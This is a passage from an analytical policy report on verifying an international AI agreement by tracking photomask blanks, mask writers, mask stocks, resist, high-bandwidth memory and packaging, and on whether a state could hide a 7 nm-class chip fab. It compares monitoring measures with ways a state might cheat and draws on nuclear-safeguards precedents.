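Blanks are the easiest purchase to watch because few companies make advanced ones. HK01's *晶片產業之戰*, a Hong Kong news feature on China's mask industry, reports that two Japanese companies, Hoya and Shin-Etsu, supply almost all the blanks for 193 nm masks used in mainland China. South Korea's S&S Tech competes in simpler blanks, but its 193 nm phase-shift blanks reach only the 55 nm generation. EUV blanks are under embargo. CFi.CN's *空白掩膜版国产替代加速 聚和材料获日企产线落地* (2026) likewise puts the Chinese-made share of 193 nm blanks at almost zero.

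An executive at a Chinese blank maker told HK01 that the country needs about 120,000 blanks a month and can make 2,000 to 3,000. His demand figure looks high, since it comes to 1.4 million a year, more than twice the number of masks that eleven mask makers reported in the 2019 survey. Even if real demand is half as large, 200 advanced blanks over two years would be a tiny part of the total, so a verifier would need separate figures for advanced blanks. Only Hoya and Shin-Etsu could supply those figures in full.

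Suppliers already do some of this checking for their own reasons. An adviser to a Japanese materials company told HK01 that its headquarters had become more cautious about allocating 193 nm blanks to China and now wanted detailed end-use information for orders that used to be routine. The answers provide a useful record, though the buyer is usually a mask shop with many customers. The checks also cause false alarms, because a mask shop that fears losing its supply has a good commercial reason to stock up, and its orders look the same as those of a state preparing for a long freeze.

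The number of suppliers may not stay small. CFi.CN reports that Juhe Materials, a Chinese company, completed its purchase of the mask blank business of South Korea's SK Enpulse in March 2026. SK Enpulse's products had passed qualification at the memory maker SK hynix. A verifier who had arranged to see the sales records of Hoya and Shin-Etsu would now need those of a Chinese-owned company too.

Monitoring the writing machines has an advantage over monitoring blanks because a machine's log records what the shop wrote, including repeated corrections that outsiders may not see. The log also covers masks that a state makes at home, provided the shop is declared.

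Laser writers typically make the majority of photomasks each year, according to Semiconductor Digest, because most masks are simple. Monitoring only electron-beam writers would cover the demanding masks in a set but miss most of the rest.

Total machine hours are a poor substitute for the logs. If a demanding mask takes 12 hours to write, two copies of all 34 take 816 hours, about a tenth of one machine's working year. Mask shops rewrite plates that fail inspection, and in a bad year a shop could easily spend that many extra hours on rewrites. The number of machines is also growing. In a survey by the eBeam Initiative (2025), an industry group, 88% of respondents expected purchases of multi-beam writers, the newest electron-beam type, to rise over the next three years.

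### Finished masks and upkeep supplies

A verifier reading sales records for finished masks would see more masks than before, but most would be the less important ones. Wang (2026), in *AI boom drives photomask outsourcing despite IP fears, Tekscend says*, reports that memory makers have long hesitated to send sensitive masks to outside shops because they fear for their intellectual property. AI demand is now pushing more of the work to independent shops, but chipmakers are sending out conventional masks and keeping the EUV ones in-house.

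The gap in monitoring is wider in China. HK01 reports that before 2020, SMIC owned the only mainland mask shop that could make masks for 28 nm and below. Other Chinese chipmakers bought such masks from Japan's Toppan and a Photronics joint venture. SMIC presumably makes the masks for its 7 nm-class processes in its own shop, so they would not appear in trade data.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data among the tools a government can use without another state's permission. It names local manufacture and the use of older chips as the ways around it. A state that makes an accelerator with a frozen design in its own fab uses both.

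A spare set of masks would also be hard to notice among ordinary orders. HK01 puts the price of a 7 nm set at about $15 million, which is around 1% of China's yearly spending on semiconductor masks if that market is worth about 10 billion yuan, as CFi.CN reports. At the 5% growth that the industry association SEMI forecast for the mask market in 2025, spending would rise by the price of nearly five such sets in a year. Tom's Hardware's *New chip crunch looming*, which puts the number of Chinese chip design companies at 3,243, describes an earlier surge in which Chinese demand filled the capacity of Toppan, Photronics and Dai Nippon Printing, and customers paid more for rushed orders. Monitoring that flagged unusual orders would have raised alarms constantly during that surge.

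A small fab that cleans its 85 masks every 20,000 to 50,000 wafers needs roughly 40 to 100 new pellicles a year. It would need them even if its masks dated from before the agreement or came from a home shop. But a hundred pellicles would be hard to notice among those a large chip industry buys. A haze outbreak at an ordinary fab, like the one Penley and Bekka described at a flash memory fab, could change orders by more than that. The small fab could also stock a few hundred pellicles, which would last it for years.

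Service visits may be more useful to monitor than sales of supplies, because an engineer has to go to the machine. According to HK01, mask inspection depends on the Japanese company Lasertec and the American company KLA. An engineer installing or repairing a mask inspection tool at an address with no declared fab or mask shop would be a strong signal. That signal would probably come once or twice in a tool's life, and a hidden fab might avoid it by checking printed wafers for repeating flaws instead of inspecting the masks.

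### Masks already inside the fab

Under stock accounting, each declared fab would list its accelerator masks, number each plate or its pod, and let inspectors check the list against the masks on its shelves. Baker describes the same routine for AI chips in data centers, where inspectors choose numbers at random and the operator has to show them the matching chips.

For one accelerator, inspectors could check all 170 masks. At a foundry with 17,000 masks, they would need to sample. If 1% of the masks (170) are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing mask. If only one set of 85 is missing, inspectors would have to check 600 for the same chance. Most false alarms would come from masks away for cleaning or repair, so the list has to track masks in transit too.

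Mask accounting alone would not detect extra wafers. A declared fab could report 240,000 wafers a year and print another 24,000, as many as the small hidden fab. Every mask would still be on its shelf with the right number. The extra wafers would wear out about 8 more of the demanding masks a year, in addition to the 82 that the declared output would use up. Estimates of mask life vary tenfold, so nobody could tell from 90 replacements that the fab had printed extra wafers.

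In principle, an inspector could estimate how many wafers a mask has printed from its wear, since 193 nm light slowly widens the mask's lines in humid air. Under the square-root law that Bartlau and colleagues fitted, printing 10% more wafers would produce only 5% more widening, or about 0.15 nm on a mask near its limit. Doubling the output would produce 41% more widening, which an electron microscope could probably measure. If the fab kept the air in its machines dry, there would be almost no widening in either case.

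The next table compares the five forms of monitoring against three ways of cheating.

| What the verifier watches | Masks made before the agreement | Masks made at home | Extra wafers on declared masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments of blanks | Nothing, unless suppliers open old records | Imported blanks, without the design | Slightly earlier replacements |
| Output of mask writers | Nothing, unless the shop kept its logs | Masks from declared shops | Slightly earlier replacements |
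| Trade in finished masks | Old sales by independent shops | Nothing | Nothing |
| Upkeep supplies | A small, steady use | A small, steady use | More cleaning, if the extra output is large |
| Stock accounting | Only masks at declared fabs | Only masks at declared fabs | Nothing |

Old records offer the best chance of detecting masks made before the agreement, but they would have to be very complete. Suppose a country used 10,000 advanced blanks a year in the five years before it signed, and investigators could account for 99% of them. The remaining 500 blanks would be enough for the demanding masks of 14 accelerator designs.

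### Declaring, sealing and destroying masks

On joining, a state would make a baseline declaration of every mask it holds for chips above some performance limit. Inspectors would tag these masks and could then seal the spare copies in their pods. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's use of more than 23,000 seals to contain nuclear material and equipment. The fab would have to call inspectors before using a sealed spare, and couldn't print wafers with it unnoticed. The unsealed first copies would still wear out, so a small fab's unmonitored reserve would fall from about eight years to four.

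There is also a precedent for monitoring equipment that a state is not using. Baker notes that the 2015 nuclear deal called for the IAEA to monitor Iran's stores of excess centrifuges and the places where it made centrifuges. These measures went beyond the agency's usual safeguards.

Cameras could cover the room where a fab keeps its masks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras for data centers, which inspectors would check on site. It also suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of comparing a building with its declared plans to rule out hidden rooms. Both methods would work at a fab. Inspectors would learn from a state's declaration how many accelerator designs it makes and where it keeps the masks, without needing to see any patterns.

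Witnessed destruction would stop masks from leaving a declared fab as scrap and being used elsewhere. Commercial fabs retire masks at fixed limits, and a retired mask may still print acceptably. Baker lists three safeguards for the disposal of chips and chipmaking machines: an inspector can be present, unattended cameras can record the work, or the owner can store the items until they are obsolete. Storage would not work for a mask with a frozen design, since the mask keeps its value as long as the chip is worth making. Inspectors would therefore need to watch the plates being broken soon after retirement, which costs little and reveals almost nothing beyond the mask's number.

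Checking patterns at mask shops is much more intrusive. The least intrusive version uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code completely. The shop would calculate a hash for each layer it writes, and a verifier would compare it with the hashes of authorized accelerator masks. A match would confirm that the mask is authorized without revealing the design.

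The lack of a match doesn't identify an unauthorized accelerator, because masks for every phone chip, car chip and revised layer in the industry would also have no match. To tell them apart, somebody has to look at the pattern, or at least its size and layout. Die size alone is not a reliable test. A rule that covers only the largest dies would miss Huawei's Ascend 950, whose dies are about half the largest size that one exposure can print. Chipmakers that hesitate to send their patterns to a supplier would also be unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

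*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines tampering with chips during design and manufacture, and finds that no single technique protects against it. It suggests using neutral third-party verifiers, sharing data in ways that protect secrets, and checking the most critical chips most closely. The same verifiers could check patterns at mask shops, though nobody has shown that a third party could read a leading chipmaker's data without the chipmaker objecting.

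Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent for sharing logs. Scher and colleagues recount that the START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to hand over almost all the telemetry from their missile tests, with the playback equipment and formatting information needed to interpret it. Logs from a mask writer would also need to come with the means to interpret them. The comparison is limited because a mask file contains a company's whole product, while telemetry described the performance of one missile.

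Detecting extra wafers would require counting them at the fab's perimeter. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) describe perimeter monitoring of nuclear sites, in which inspectors draw conclusions only from what enters and leaves. At a fab, inspectors would count blank wafers going in and finished ones coming out, and look for pods of masks in both directions, without seeing the process. The cost would come from staffing every exit of a busy plant.

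| Measure | What it would stop | What inspectors learn | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration with tags | Undeclared masks at declared fabs | Number of designs and copies, location of stores | One long count, then samples |
| Seals on spare copies | Quiet use of the reserve | Almost nothing more | A visit whenever the fab needs a spare |
| Witnessed destruction | Retired masks going to a hidden fab | Which masks wore out, and when | Low |
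| Pattern checks | Unauthorized masks from declared shops | Possibly every customer's design | Very high |
| Wafer counts at the exits | Extra wafers | Total output | Permanent staff at each fab |

None of these measures would find a mask set that a state had moved to an undeclared site before the baseline. Baker's history of nuclear inspection describes a similar problem, in which a system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four states. It began three of those investigations mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off, and its own routine processes did not prompt any of the four.

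### Signals that grow with output

Over the eight years that a small fab might print from one stock of masks, its other inputs add up.

| Input | Small fab's use in a year | Use in eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | None after the first 170 | 170 in total |
| Immersion resist | About 1,600 liters | About 13,000 liters |
| Stacks of high-bandwidth memory | About 3 million | About 25 million |
| Finished packages, two dies each | About 385,000 | About 3 million |

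The resist figure assumes 2 milliliters for each of the 34 demanding layers. The memory and package figures use the 770,000 good dies a year calculated earlier.

Resist is useful to a verifier mainly because it spoils, usually within months, so a state can't buy ten years' supply in advance. It also comes from abroad. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for immersion resist. But a small fab's purchases would be hard to spot, because they would add only about 3% to what SMIC's advanced lines use, and other Chinese fabs buy immersion resist for ordinary chips and memory. Foreign suppliers could probably detect such a fab only if it ordered resist directly, or if the declared fabs' records were accurate to within a few percent.

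High-bandwidth memory is a much better signal, because the small fab would use more stacks than Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Even a fab a tenth as large would need 15% of that output. This advantage will shrink as CXMT grows. Its share of the world market for DRAM, the memory these stacks are built from, rose from 4.7% to 7.6% in one quarter, according to Financial News' *China, in Pursuit of Samsung and SK hynix, Begins Mass Production* (2026). A state could also stockpile memory before the agreement, much as Huawei stockpiled it, but the stockpile would have to be large enough for all the planned output.

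Monitoring packaging would work nearly as well. Assembling 385,000 accelerators a year means more than a thousand a day, about half the rate at which Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship them in 2025. Outside China, TSMC dominates the type of packaging that leading accelerators need, so its records would cover most of it. Huawei's supply chain packages accelerators separately, so a verifier would need access to those lines too.

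In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes using the foundry's production records. During testing, a fab burns an identifier into each die by blowing tiny fuses that nobody can restore. The industry-standard version encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read the identifier through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

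Cankaya wants TSMC to arrange all its identifiers in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces a database to one hash, and to publish only that hash. The list would stay secret. If anybody later deleted or changed an entry, the list would no longer match the published hash. Inspectors with clearance could see individual entries when they needed them.

This would help detect the extra wafers that mask accounting misses. A fab that prints undeclared wafers must either record them, which raises the total, or leave them out and risk an inspector finding one of their chips. If 10% of the chips in a data center came from unrecorded wafers, checking 50 would almost certainly find at least one.

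The proposal fits TSMC better than it fits a state-controlled fab. Cankaya calls the possibility of a false original record somewhat contrived, since TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. For a fab whose own government plans to cheat, a false record is the main risk. He infers, without confirmation from the company, that TSMC keeps such an archive, and he points out that the record shows which chips exist but not where they went. Employees used to track chips by watching a production run and accompanying the crates to their destination, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls that method expensive and open to abuse.

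### Whether a fab can be hidden

All of this matters less if nobody can hide a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab able to make frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They point to a concentrated supply chain, in which ASML alone makes EUV machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult" to build and that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect one.

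The argument is strong for chips that need EUV but weaker for China's 7 nm-class accelerators. These accelerators need no EUV machines, SMIC makes them instead of TSMC, and CXMT is a fourth source of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten say that fab controls weaken as a violation requires less computing. They expect hidden data centers to become the harder problem first, because a covert fab would still be larger and easier to find.

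That comparison depends on the size of the fab. If a 7 nm-class wafer takes 1,000 to 2,000 kWh to make, a fab printing 2,000 wafers a month draws about 3 to 5 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection of data centers at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A fab has other signs, such as deliveries of chemicals and gases, and it needs hundreds of skilled staff who might talk. On power alone, though, the fab would be less conspicuous than the data centers its chips would fill. Its yearly output of 385,000 H100-equivalents would draw at least 385 MW, and about 800 MW at the efficiency of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

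Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The small fab would pass 100,000 in about three months. A state that wanted only 10,000 a year would need about 50 wafers a month, which a research line could print, so a baseline declaration should cover research lines as well as factories.

Chinese reports from 2026 add to the doubts about whether a fab could stay hidden, though none describes a hidden fab. Huali plans a 7 nm line, so a second Chinese company, after SMIC, is learning that process. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna has begun producing immersion lithography machines. It planned about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A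 source told Reuters that the machines need further testing and remain far behind ASML's. Financial News adds that they trail in performance, productivity and yield. James expects the first viable Chinese machine for 7 nm only by 2038.

Twenty machines that can't yet make 7 nm chips well would not equip a hidden accelerator fab. But a machine bought from a Chinese state company leaves no record at ASML and needs no foreign service engineer, so verifiers will lose one of their best outside sources of information once such machines work well enough.

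Aishengna was founded in August 2023, had 7 billion yuan in registered capital, and has no website. Reporters identified it almost three years later, through a source and corporate records that listed it at the same address as a lithography startup. Nobody was looking for it under a treaty, and the state had less reason to hide it than it would a banned fab. Barnett and colleagues propose watching for the construction of new fabs, and this case suggests that company registers and job advertisements deserve as much attention as satellite images.

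China's supply of other inputs is uneven. ECNS's *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (2026) quotes a Gartner analyst as saying that Chinese fabs increasingly use domestic tools for everything except lithography. Naura, a Chinese maker of etching machines and other equipment, ranked fifth in the world by sales in 2025.

| Input | Chinese supply in 2026 | Who outside China would still notice a purchase |
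|---|---|---|
| Etching and other process tools | Common in Chinese fabs | Fewer suppliers each year |
| Immersion lithography machines | About five, still in testing | ASML, through sales and service |
| Immersion resist | Under 1% of the market | Foreign resist makers |
| Advanced mask blanks | Almost none | Hoya and Shin-Etsu |
| Mask making | More than 15 independent shops, plus SMIC's own | Makers of mask writers and inspection tools |
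| High-bandwidth memory | About 2 million stacks expected | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron |

Mask shops have spread fastest, but not at the advanced end. HK01 reports that domestic makers supply less than 3% of China's masks for 28 nm and below, a share that has barely changed in three years. The figure is hard to reconcile with SMIC making its own masks for 7 nm-class chips, unless it covers only masks that companies sell to one another.

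A hidden fab with a frozen design that depends on foreign blanks and resist needs the blanks mainly until its mask set is complete, but it needs the resist for as long as it runs. Jiangsu Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to develop resist for 193 nm machines, told reporters that its revenue from that resist passed 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in 2024. Because those sales are so small, a Chinese fab making 7 nm-class accelerators will probably need foreign resist for several more years.
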